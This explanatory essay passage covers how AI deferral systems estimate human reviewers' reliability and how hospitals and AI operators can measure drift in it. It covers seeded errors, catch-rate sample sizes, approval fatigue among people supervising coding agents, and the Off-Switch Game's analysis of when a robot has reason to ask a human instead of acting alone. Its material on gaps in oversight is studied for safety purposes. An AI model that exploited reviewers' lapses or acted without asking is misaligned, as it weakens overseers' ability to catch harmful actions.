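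The simulation probably makes planning look more useful than it would be in a hospital. At a given workload, the simulated person is equally accurate on every image, so the images that are hard for the AI are no harder for the person. Suppose the radiologist in the example above also found the hard scans difficult, and was right on 75% of them when fresh and 65% when tired. Saving the radiologist for them would then gain five correct answers instead of ten.

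### Whether the fatigue curve is right

FALCON's inputs include how much the person has done but not how often they were right, so the system cannot detect when someone does not tire as its assumed fatigue curve predicts. Zhang and colleagues checked their assumption against a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' correct recall rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON still did better than the other methods when the simulated person followed the decline seen in that study.

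A much larger study of real screening found no such fall. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed how 360 experts in England read the mammograms of 1,069,566 women. Cancer detection did not change significantly as experts read up to 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. In one arm of the trial that supplied the data, two experts read the same batch in opposite orders, and recalls fell for both, so the order of the women does not explain the change.

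A system that assumed these experts were tiring would have taken scans away from them as their overall accuracy improved. But they chose their own pace and breaks, so some may have stopped when they felt tired. The result may not hold for a radiologist who has to read whatever the system sends.

Neither deferral method accounts for breaks. The experts' recall rate was higher again when they resumed reading, at about 4.7% after a break of at least 20 minutes and 5% after a break of at least eight hours. A deferral system that sends a radiologist one scan every half hour might therefore keep their false alarm rate at its level from the start of a session, when it is highest. This is an extrapolation, because the experts in the study read long runs of scans.

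One remedy is to measure how workload affects people's performance before deciding which tasks to refer to them. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) did this in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, where participants classified objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or not under time pressure. They first estimated experimentally how participants' performance depended on the number of tasks they had. For each possible load, their method ranks the tasks by how much referring them to a person would reduce the expected loss, and selects those at the top. It then chooses the load with the lowest total loss.

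In a later experiment, this policy did significantly better than one that did not use the machine's observations of individual tasks. Both policies used the model of how people perform under load, so the result shows that choosing the right tasks to refer improves performance, but not how much the workload model contributed.

### Which kinds of drift the methods cover

The recurrent network mainly tracks intrinsic drift. The feedback it receives would also reflect changes the system had caused, but the network makes each decision as if deferring had no effect on the person's later accuracy. It would keep sending scans to the radiologist who tires easily until the radiologist's answers got worse, and only then hold scans back. FALCON models one kind of performative drift, the fatigue caused by the workload its own decisions create, so it can hold scans back before the radiologist gets tired.

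Neither method models trust, automation bias or deskilling. Their simulated people judge each deferred case without seeing an AI output, so they have no advice to trust or copy. Apart from the replayed answers, all the evidence for both methods comes from simulated people.

FALCON leaves out deskilling, and including it could reverse FALCON's advice. Its simulated person starts every session fresh, and their performance never suffers because the AI handled a case. If skill fades without practice, as in the model by Huang and Vishnoi, keeping routine scans from a radiologist might keep them accurate this afternoon but make them less accurate next year. To balance these effects, a system would need to plan over months as well as hours.

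### When a system stops asking

A deferral system can measure a person's accuracy only on the cases it gives them. Suppose the system is right on 85% of a certain kind of scan, and a radiologist who is usually right on 90% drops to 80% during an illness. The system correctly stops handing over these scans. When the radiologist recovers, the system has no new readings that would show the improvement, so it keeps the scans, and the hospital makes 500 more errors per 10,000 scans than it would if the radiologist read them.

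Mou and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their network keeps using the last result it received, so a wrong answer given just before the system stopped deferring could stay in its input indefinitely. The network may resume deferring after lunch if people in its training data usually recovered then, but people don't recover from illness on a regular schedule.

The missing feedback mostly prevents a system from correcting estimates that are too low. A system that overrates a radiologist keeps handing over scans and collects the evidence that corrects its estimate, but one that underrates the radiologist stops handing them over and loses that evidence. Its mistake can then last even when the estimate is not self-fulfilling.

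The obvious remedy is exploratory deferral, in which the system hands over a few cases it would otherwise keep. Suppose the hospital sends the radiologist one in every 20 of these scans. While the radiologist's accuracy is still 80%, this causes 25 extra errors per 10,000 scans. After 4,000 scans, the hospital has 200 readings, enough to recognise fairly reliably that the radiologist's accuracy has returned to 90%. Once the system resumes deferring, the hospital avoids 5 errors per 100 scans.

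The total harm is small, but it falls on the patients whose scans go to the less accurate reader. The hospital also needs the true diagnosis for each exploratory scan, which may take months. It could reduce the harm by choosing scans on which the system is least sure, but it would then learn about the radiologist's accuracy only on scans like those. Audits with known errors can supply some of the missing feedback without putting patients at risk.

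### Methods that learn while they run

Several methods from 2026 decide how much to explore as cases arrive. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* uses the simplest approach, deciding at random whether to explore, with probability *t*<sup>−1/3</sup> at case *t*, capped at one half. Over 10,000 cases it would explore about 700 times. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the total extra loss over *T* cases, compared with the best fixed rule of the same type, grows no faster than *T*<sup>2/3</sup>. With eight times as many cases, this limit is four times as high, so the limit per case halves. The rate improves to √*T* if one choice is almost certainly the best in every case.

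A hospital could not use this scheme unchanged. When the system explores, it chooses at random among the experts and its own possible answers. With two diagnoses and one radiologist, two thirds of the exploratory cases would get a random diagnosis. The shrinking probability of exploration is also a poor match for people who keep changing, because the system would take longer to detect a radiologist's recovery if it came late in the system's life.

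A system wastes fewer cases if it explores where the evidence is thin. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that passes some questions to experts and whose own accuracy is unknown. A few lucky answers could make the model look better than it is, and the system would then stop asking the experts who could show otherwise. To prevent this, the method uses the lowest accuracy reasonably consistent with the evidence. Over 10,000 questions, a model that got its first 20 checked answers right would count as only about 56% accurate, and one that got 100 out of 100 right would count as 89% accurate. The method also counts against each deferral the delay it causes to later questions in the experts' queue, much as the rule for a tiring radiologist counts the later errors a deferral causes.

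The experts in that study are always right. For a fallible radiologist, the equivalent would be to assume the highest accuracy the evidence still allows, so that the system keeps asking until it has good reason to stop. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) uses a bonus of this kind for experts who give numerical forecasts. Its method also learns to correct each expert's answers. A forecaster who always overestimates temperatures looks unreliable at first but becomes useful once the system subtracts the error. Without the bonus, the system might give up on the forecaster before learning the correction.

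Exploration may be unnecessary if the system has good records from before deployment. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses an archive to learn how experts' forecasts vary together, so that one expert's answer also helps the system predict the experts it did not ask. If two experts' forecasts have a correlation of 0.6, hearing one reduces the variance of the system's prediction of the other by 36%. If all the radiologists on a night shift tire together, a few readings from one of them would help the system estimate the rest. But an archive from before deployment contains no examples of how radiologists change because of the system.

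All four online methods assume that asking a person does not change their accuracy. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* lets experts drift, but only along a path fixed in advance. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* calls its version of the assumption non-intervention and compares it to a forecast that does not affect the weather.

Exploratory deferral can mislead a hospital when a radiologist's accuracy depends on workload. A radiologist who tires easily would read one scan in 20 while fresh and score 90%. The system would then hand over all the scans, and their accuracy would fall to 80%. A radiologist who needs practice might get too little of it from one scan in 20 and stay at 75%, so the system would never resume deferring. Only a long period with a full workload would correct either mistake. For the radiologist who is out of practice, this would add 10 errors per 100 scans at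 the start, and fewer as the skill returned.

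## Measuring human reliability after deployment

Exploratory deferral gives a system fresh readings from a radiologist, but the hospital still has to decide what to compare them with. Once an AI is in use, there are three possible human baselines, each suited to a different question. The baseline readings can come from radiologists who have never worked with the AI, from those who have but are reading without it, or from those who are reading with it.

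### Three baselines

The table gives invented accuracy figures for three groups of radiologists who read the same kind of scan in the same month.

| Radiologists | Accuracy | Question the figure answers |
|---|---|---|
| Have never used the AI | 88% | How well would they read if the hospital had never introduced it? |
| Have used it for a year, working without it today | 82% | How well will they read if it breaks down tomorrow? |
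| Have used it for a year, working with it today | 87% | How well do they read now? |

If a hospital compares how accurate its regular AI users are with and without the AI, it will find that the AI adds 5 percentage points. That is a good reason not to switch it off immediately. But the hospital would be wrong to conclude that introducing the AI raised accuracy, because radiologists who never used it are 1 point more accurate than those who use it every day. If the hospital plans for an AI outage using the 88% accuracy it measured before the AI arrived, it will expect 1,200 errors per 10,000 scans and get 1,800.

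*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) formally defines the differences between these groups and adds a fourth group, people seeing the AI's advice for the first time. Suppose that group scores 90%. The immediate effect, which compares first-time users with people who never had the AI, is then +2 points (90 against 88). The habituation effect, which compares long-standing users with first-time users, is −3 points (87 against 90). These add up to the global effect of −1 point. The skilling effect, which compares long-standing users whose AI is off with people who never had it, is −6 points (82 against 88).

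In this example, the AI helps at first, but the benefit wears off. Wang and Baiocchi point out that people may have come to follow the AI too readily or may have started to ignore it. They suggest interviews to find out which. Catch rates would also help, since people who follow the AI too readily will catch fewer of its errors, while people who ignore it will reject more of its right answers.

Someone who has never used the AI has no catch rate. On yes-or-no questions, the nearest equivalent is their unaided accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong. The British eye-tracking study used this measure for comparison.

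The hardest group to find is people who have never been exposed to the AI. Records from before deployment are a poor substitute because patients and working conditions also change. This is the main weakness of the Polish colonoscopy study. A hospital can keep some radiologists from using the AI for comparison, but only if those radiologists agree.

### A comparison group that wore away

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lost part of its comparison group. METR was studying speed, not accuracy, but the same thing could happen in a study of reliability.

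In METR's experiments, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The first study ran in early 2025. The second began in August 2025, and METR collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
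|---|---|---|
| First study | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second study, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second study, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later estimates are consistent with AI making no difference. METR also considers them unreliable because more developers than before declined to take part, not wanting to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

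When developers hold back tasks on which AI helps, the measured time saving is too small. Suppose AI halves the time for half of all tasks and doesn't affect the rest, and that all tasks would take equally long without it. The true saving is 25%. If developers hold back half of the tasks on which AI helps, those tasks make up only a third of the sample, and the measured saving drops to 17%. Because of this bias, METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI speeds developers up.

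METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers another reason to refuse or be choosy. From interviews and surveys, METR concluded that higher expectations of AI were the main cause and that the pay cut probably contributed. The experiment cannot separate the two, because both changed between the studies. But lower pay cannot be the whole explanation, because a participant in the better-paid first study wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had held back important or daunting tasks to avoid doing them without AI.

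The tasks that developers did submit also had problems. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the draw ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they could not say how long the task had taken.

If a hospital asked for volunteers to work without AI, the radiologists who depend on it most could be the first to refuse. If so, the volunteers would mostly be people who still read scans well alone, and the hospital would overestimate how well its staff would cope if the AI broke down. Assigning each person, rather than each case, to work with or without AI would stop participants from holding back particular cases, but METR expects that more people would refuse to take part.

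METR's later work partly avoids the problem by no longer asking anyone to give up AI. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, people estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR doubts that the effects were that large. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that people in earlier research had overestimated how much AI helped them.

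METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study published in November, gave all participants the same task, which was to make a program for training an AI model run faster. It randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of work to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Participants could not hold back tasks, and none had to work without AI. But because both groups had AI help, the study cannot show what people can do unaided. A hospital that wants to know this should measure unaided performance before it introduces AI, and keep a comparison group from the start.

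### Why hiding advice on one case affects the next

The two baselines for people who already use the AI look easier to measure. The hospital can hide the AI's output on a random selection of scans and compare the radiologists' accuracy with and without it. This works if what a radiologist saw on earlier scans doesn't affect how they judge the current one.

In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) argue that this assumption often fails. Their main example is an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a computer-generated risk score for defendants with even case numbers and no score for the others. A judge who gets a score only half the time may give it little weight in order to treat all defendants consistently.

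Raji and Liu describe this with a simple formula. Let *J* be the probability that the judge follows the advice when it conflicts with their own view, and *z* the share of earlier cases that came with advice. Then

$$J = b + a z$$

where *b* is the judge's willingness to follow advice without any earlier exposure and *a* is the influence of exposure. Suppose both are 0.4 for a radiologist. With advice on every scan, the radiologist follows it in 80% of conflicts, but with advice on half the scans, only in 60%. If the AI on its own would recall 5 percentage points more women than the radiologist would, showing its advice on every scan raises recalls by 4 points. An experiment that hides half the advice finds an increase of 3.

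An experiment that hides half of the AI's advice can also overstate the AI's influence. A radiologist with limited time may follow the AI less often if it marks too many scans as suspicious, and one who learns of its mistakes may trust it less. Hiding half the advice also hides half the alarms and mistakes, so the radiologist follows the remaining advice more readily than they would if they saw all of it.

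The researchers who ran the Wisconsin experiment tested whether one case affected the next and found no significant effects. Raji and Liu reply that the test could not have detected this kind of effect, because it checked whether the order of the cases mattered, and reordering them leaves the average amount of advice the same. When Raji and Liu simulated several judges using the Wisconsin data, changing how the advice was divided among the judges altered the estimated effect by up to ten times for one group of defendants and hardly at all for another. The simulated judges followed the formulas, so these results show how large the error could be but don't measure the error in the actual experiment.

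Hiding some of the AI's answers can also distort the catch rate. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people agree with the AI more often the more they have seen of it, whether or not it is right. Suppose a radiologist's catch rate starts at 40% and would fall to 20% after long use of the AI on every scan. If the hospital hides half of the AI's answers, the catch rate falls only to 30%, and the hospital underestimates how much its normal practice lowers it.

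Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomising people instead of cases, which they call a stepped double wedge design. Some radiologists always have the AI and some never do. Others start using it at different times, and the rest begin with it and stop at different times. In any month, the hospital can measure the immediate effect by comparing people who have just started using the AI with people who never had it. It can measure the skilling effect by comparing people who have just stopped with that same group. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed addressed people's adaptation to the algorithm in any way.

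The design needs a lot of people. In simulations of growing automation bias, it needed at least about 175 decision-makers to estimate the overall effect more accurately than case-by-case withholding when earlier exposure mattered a great deal, and about 3,700 when it mattered little. One reason is that each person's decisions resemble one another, so a hundred readings from one radiologist provide less information than one reading from each of a hundred radiologists. A single hospital could not run such a trial, though a national screening programme might. The trial would also need people willing to go without the AI throughout, which METR found increasingly hard to arrange.

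### Detecting drift that predictions cause

None of these comparisons shows whether the estimate a system acts on changes the person. Gower-Winter and colleagues developed CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection to test for the general problem. The method temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed alternating pattern.

Take a bank that suspects its loan decisions affect who applies, because people who hear that someone like them got a loan are more likely to try. The test has four steps:

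1. The bank divides applicants into two groups by a single feature, such as income. It predicts that everyone in one group will repay and that everyone in the other will not.
2. After a set number of applications, it swaps the two predictions, and it keeps swapping them at regular intervals.
3. For each interval, it measures how the mix of applicants changed between the first applications and the last.
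4. A statistical test compares the changes that followed correct predictions with those that followed wrong ones.

If applicants respond to the predictions, the mix of applicants will change direction when the bank swaps its predictions. Other causes, such as a recession, may also change the mix, but those changes would not be expected to switch direction at every swap. The method therefore separates performative from intrinsic drift as a randomised experiment does, by controlling the suspected cause.

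Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, usually with a swap every 1,000. The table shows how often it flagged performative drift in two of these experiments, each with 50 runs per setting. In the first, each prediction made similar cases rarer, and in the second it made them more common, but for only one of the two classes. Strength is how much one prediction changed the weight of similar cases. The weights started between 0 and 1.

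| Strength of the effect | Predictions make cases rarer | Predictions make one class more common |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

The method finds strong effects nearly every time and misses weak ones. Across all the experiments, it gave false alarms in 0% to 20% of runs without performative drift. This rate is higher than it should be for a test set at a 1% significance level, though Gower-Winter and colleagues consider it low.

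Sudden outside changes did little harm unless they happened more often than the swaps. Gradual changes did not distort the method's results in the simulations, though they could if a cluster of cases happened to move from one group to the other within an interval.

For comparison, the researchers ran a standard detector that checks for a rise in the model's error rate. It missed the drift in every experiment, because self-fulfilling predictions can lower the error rate. A second standard detector, which monitors the incoming cases, usually flagged the drift when the model was causing it, but could not identify the cause.

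The method has never been tested on real performative drift. In *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks*, Makowski, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2025) say they know of no public dataset confirmed to contain such drift. Gower-Winter and colleagues therefore added artificial drift to three real datasets. The method worked almost perfectly on two but failed on the third, a set of credit card transactions in which the rarer class made up only 0.172% of the data.

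To adapt the idea to human reviewers, a hospital would have to alternate the reliability estimate that the system acts on and measure changes in the radiologist's accuracy, not in the mix of cases. For a month, the system would treat a radiologist as highly reliable on chest scans and unreliable on bone scans, and so send them many chest scans and few bone scans. The next month it would do the reverse. Suppose the radiologist's accuracy on one type of scan falls by 6 points in months when they read many of them and rises by 2 points in months when they read few. Longer shifts or a new scanner could not explain this 8-point difference unless they happened to follow the same timetable.

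Several obstacles remain. The simulations had 100 intervals, which at one a month would take more than eight years, so the hospital would need many radiologists on staggered timetables. Deskilling may take longer than a month to appear, but longer intervals give outside changes more time to interfere. Cancer is rare in screening, and the method failed on the credit card data because of a similar imbalance. The hospital would also have to avoid retraining the system during the test, because Makowski and colleagues found in simulations that each retraining changes how performative drift behaves.

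The test is most useful when a system is new. In the simulations, the drift became harder to detect when a model that caused it handled even a quarter of the cases, because the model soon brought the stream to a stable state. The test also requires deliberately wrong predictions, and Gower-Winter and colleagues accept that another method is necessary where these would be unethical. A hospital could limit the harm by alternating only scans on which the system and the radiologist are about equally accurate.

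### Seeded errors, drills and unaided tests

Most hospitals will want something simpler. The table compares four tools, including the random withholding of advice.

| Tool | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly withheld advice | Accuracy of current users with and without the AI's output | People respond differently to advice they see only some of the time |
| Seeded known errors | Catch rate | People become more alert, or recognise the fakes |
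| Drills without the AI | How current users cope when it is missing | People know about the drill and may put off hard cases |
| Periodic unaided tests | Change in unaided accuracy on a fixed kind of case | People read differently in a test |

Only seeded errors directly measure how often reviewers catch the AI's mistakes. The hospital attaches a wrong AI output to an archived scan with a known diagnosis, mixes it into a reviewer's ordinary work and records whether the reviewer rejects it. Asking reviewers how much they trust the AI is no substitute. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that overreliance is a behavior, not a feeling or attitude, and that trust is only one of its causes.

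Airports have used a similar method for years. Threat image projection software adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to X-ray images of real luggage, and security officers find out afterwards whether they caught a fake. Under EU rules, many airports retrain officers who catch too few fakes, and these officers must pass a test before they return to work.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, examined the fake threat images used at one European airport, where officers caught 88% of them. They asked 51 officers to rate 600 of the images. After correcting for how they sampled the images, they found that 34% of the airport's fakes had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that passed through another object, or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If officers caught every one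 of these, they caught only about 82% of the rest. Among images of loose items in a tray, 65% were unrealistic, compared with 8% of images of bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the system still serves its purpose, since most of the fakes looked real.

A hospital could make its seeded errors realistic by reusing mistakes its AI has made. But it knows only about the mistakes that someone noticed, which are probably easier to catch than the rest. The measured catch rate would then be too high, though a fall in it would still be evidence that staff had become less reliable.

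Seeded errors also change the behaviour they measure. In the first experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people searched for a letter T that appeared in 10% of 250 displays. They found more of these targets when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and were followed by feedback. The extra displays raised the share containing a T from 10% to 25%. A later experiment suggested that people improved because they expected more targets, not because of the feedback alone.

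The test itself makes people more vigilant, which is good for safety, but it means that the result describes reviewers who receive seeded errors. Their catch rate may drop if the hospital stops seeding them. The benefit was also largely limited to targets that resembled the seeded ones. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. The extra displays drew people's eyes towards items that looked like the seeded target, but did not change how many items they inspected. A reviewer who sees many seeded errors of one kind may therefore score well on those but catch no more of the others than before.

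The hospital should also record how often reviewers reject correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a catch rate of 100%. Statistical measures that combine the two rates are meant to show how well someone can tell right from wrong, regardless of how readily they raise an alarm. But *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) found that two common measures fell when airport security officers were simply told to raise alarms more readily. A hospital that relied on such a measure could mistake a change in caution for a loss of skill, so it should look at the two rates separately.

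A drill that switches the AI off for a day or a week shows how its users would manage if it broke down, including whether they could keep up with the work. Results may be worse on the first day, while people readjust to working alone. If staff know the date in advance, they may leave difficult cases until the AI returns, as developers in METR's study held back tasks, and the results will be too reassuring. The hospital can prevent this by allocating the cases before it announces the drill. A poor result does not prove deskilling, which would require comparing the staff with people who never had the AI or with how they themselves read cases before it arrived.

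Periodic unaided tests make that second comparison possible. The hospital gives each radiologist a set of archived scans before the AI arrives and an equally difficult set every few months afterwards. It knows the true diagnoses, so it can score the tests immediately. Radiologists may do better on the tests than in the clinic, especially if cancer is more common in the tests, as it was in the study by Evans and colleagues. The paper on probe trials cites a study in which people found more targets when a camera was recording them, so being watched may also raise scores. If these effects stay the same across tests, a fall in the score still indicates a loss of skill. However, frequent tests could give radiologists some of the practice they need, and the tested radiologists would then keep skills that their untested colleagues lose.

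### How many seeded errors a hospital needs

A few seeded errors a month cannot show whether a catch rate has changed. To compare two periods, let *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> be the true catch rates in each. The usual approximation for the number of seeded errors needed in each period is

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The value 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a fall from 90% to 80%, the fraction is 0.25 divided by 0.01, or 25, so *n* is 196, about 200 in each period.

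| Fall in catch rate | Seeded errors needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 59 |
| 90% to 80% | 196 |
| 90% to 85% | 682 |
| 30% to 20% | 290 |

If an operator's safety argument assumes that reviewers catch 90% of errors, but the operator seeds only 50 errors per period to check this, the operator would miss a fall to 80% about seven times in ten.

Waiting for natural errors would take far longer than seeding them. If the AI is wrong on 2% of scans, a reviewer has to read 10,000 scans to see 200 errors, and someone has to establish the true diagnosis for all 10,000 to identify the errors. Seeding 200 errors among those 10,000 scans provides 200 errors with known answers, but raises the share of wrong outputs the reviewer sees from 2% to nearly 4%. Over a quarter with 65 working days, each reviewer would see about three seeded errors a day.

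A team of ten could share the testing, with 20 seeded errors each. That would be enough to detect a fall in the team's average, provided the same people took part in both periods, so that lasting differences between them cancelled out. But if one reviewer's catch rate fell from 90% to 50% and the others stayed at 90%, the average would fall only to 86%, and the hospital would have less than a one in four chance of noticing the drop.

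Finding the cause of a fall in the catch rate takes more seeded errors than detecting the fall. Suppose the hospital suspects that its new rule for allocating scans is the cause, and keeps half its reviewers on the old rule for comparison. If the catch rate falls from 90% to 80% under the new rule and stays at 90% under the old one, the hospital needs about 340 seeded errors per group in each period to distinguish the difference from chance. That is roughly 1,350 in total, compared with 400 to show only that the catch rate has fallen.

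## Oversight that assumes a stable human baseline

An operator who has measured reviewers' catch rate will often want to use the figure to argue that a system is safe. The operator might be a hospital whose radiologists check an AI's reports. It might also be a company whose staff approve the actions of an AI agent, a system with tools that let it do things such as run commands on a computer. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

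1. In testing, reviewers caught a certain share of the AI's harmful actions.
2. Deployment leaves that share unchanged.
3. The operator therefore knows the residual risk, meaning the harm that will get past the reviewers.

The conclusion also depends on how many harmful actions the AI attempts, which the operator must estimate separately. The first premise is a measurement, though the figure may be too high if harmful actions were much more common in the test than in real work. The second premise is a prediction about people. Deployment changes how often reviewers see errors, how many actions they review in a day and what they expect of the AI, and any of these can change the catch rate.

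To support the second premise, the operator would need to measure catch rates in real work, both at launch and after reviewers have used the system for months, and at both the beginning and end of long sessions. If the catch rate has stayed at 90%, the operator would need about 560 seeded errors in each period to show with the usual confidence that it has not dropped by more than five points. The result would apply only to the kinds of harm the operator seeded.

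### Counting the harmful actions that get through

If an AI attempts *H* harmful actions and reviewers have a catch rate of *c*, the number that get through is

$$\text{missed} = H\,(1-c)$$

The table applies this to 10,000 actions.

| Harmful actions | Catch rate | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| 20 | 50% | 10 | 10 |

If the catch rate falls from 90% to 60%, four times as many harmful actions get through. In the third row, the AI has improved and attempts only 20 harmful actions. Reviewers now catch only half of them, but they miss 10, the same number as at the start. An operator who counted only incidents would conclude that nothing had changed.

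The difference matters if the AI later fails in a new way, perhaps after an update or when people use it for a new task. If it goes back to attempting 100 harmful actions, reviewers who catch half will miss 50, while the original reviewers would have missed 10. They may miss even more, because they have no practice with the new kind of failure.

A drop in rejections can mean that the AI has improved or that reviewers are missing more. Suppose that reviewers used to reject 90 of every 10,000 actions and now reject 10, and that every rejection is correct. The AI may now attempt only 11 harmful actions, of which one gets through. Or it may still attempt 100, of which 90 get through because the reviewers have almost stopped looking. The operator can tell these cases apart only by finding the harmful actions that reviewers approved, or by planting some and checking how many the reviewers catch.

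### How people supervise coding agents

Software developers already supervise AI agents every day. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how they do this with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action by default, but users could let it approve its actions automatically. They could also interrupt it during a turn, the stretch of work from when the agent starts to when it stops.

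| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

The newer users had completed fewer than 50 sessions in the first row and around 10 in the second. The 40% figure is for users with about 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong.

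The data fit that account but do not establish it. Everyone in the approval data had signed up since September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February 2026 was an unusually heavy user, who may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more interruptions. People interrupt for many reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions that the company's model classified, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Nobody counted how many harmful actions the agent attempted, so a higher interruption rate does not show that users catch a larger share of them.

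Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) comes closer to measuring a catch rate. Users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. That figure alone reveals little about how well they catch harmful requests, because if only 1% of requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

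Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. A test that placed every dangerous command near the start would have overstated how often testers reject them later in the session.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The same pattern could also arise because dangerous commands were rare or because trust grew with each harmless request. Part of the drop may also come from differences between testers, since those who got through 50 requests may have been people who approved quickly.

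The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where none of their own code was at risk, so developers might be more careful on real projects. Anthropic also used the result to justify a change to its product. But a 90% catch rate would seem a safe assumption only if the effect were much smaller in real work.

### The off-switch game

A reviewer can catch only what the machine submits for review. Some systems decide for themselves when to ask, and a theoretical model shows how that decision can depend on the reviewer's reliability. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed a robot that wants to do whatever is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the person, where a negative *U* means the action does harm. The person knows *U*, while the robot has only a probability for each possible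 value. The robot can do one of three things:

- It can act without asking, which yields *U*.
- It can ask and wait. The person then either allows the action, which yields *U*, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.

Write π(*U*) for the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*. The robot's incentive to ask is the expected value of asking minus the value of its better alternative:

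$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

A perfectly rational person allows a robot's proposed action exactly when it does no harm. Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 90% chance of being worth 1 and a 10% chance of being worth −4. On average, acting without asking is worth 0.5, while asking is worth 0.9 because the person will stop the action if it is harmful. With a rational person, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

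This changes if the person makes mistakes. At the extreme, if someone switches the robot off at random, the robot learns nothing about the action's worth from the decision, and asking is never better than its best alternative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the toddler an off switch.

Between these extremes, they model a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake:

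$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

If β is close to 0 the person is almost perfectly rational, and if β is very large the decision is close to a coin toss. When the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here π′ measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the value of the action, and *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of asking someone who can tell good actions from bad ones. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if those corrections were unrelated to the action's value.

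For this model of the person, the condition for asking reduces to

$$\beta < \frac{\sigma^2}{2|\mu|}$$

If μ and σ are both 1, the robot should ask when β is below 0.5. A person at that limit would stop 88% of actions worth −1. If the robot's uncertainty σ is 0.5 and μ is still 1, the limit drops to 0.125, and a person at that limit would stop more than 99.9% of the same actions. So the more confident the robot is, the more reliable the person must be for the robot to have reason to ask.

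Designers cannot fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants is easier to correct but less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

### How a low reliability estimate could confirm itself

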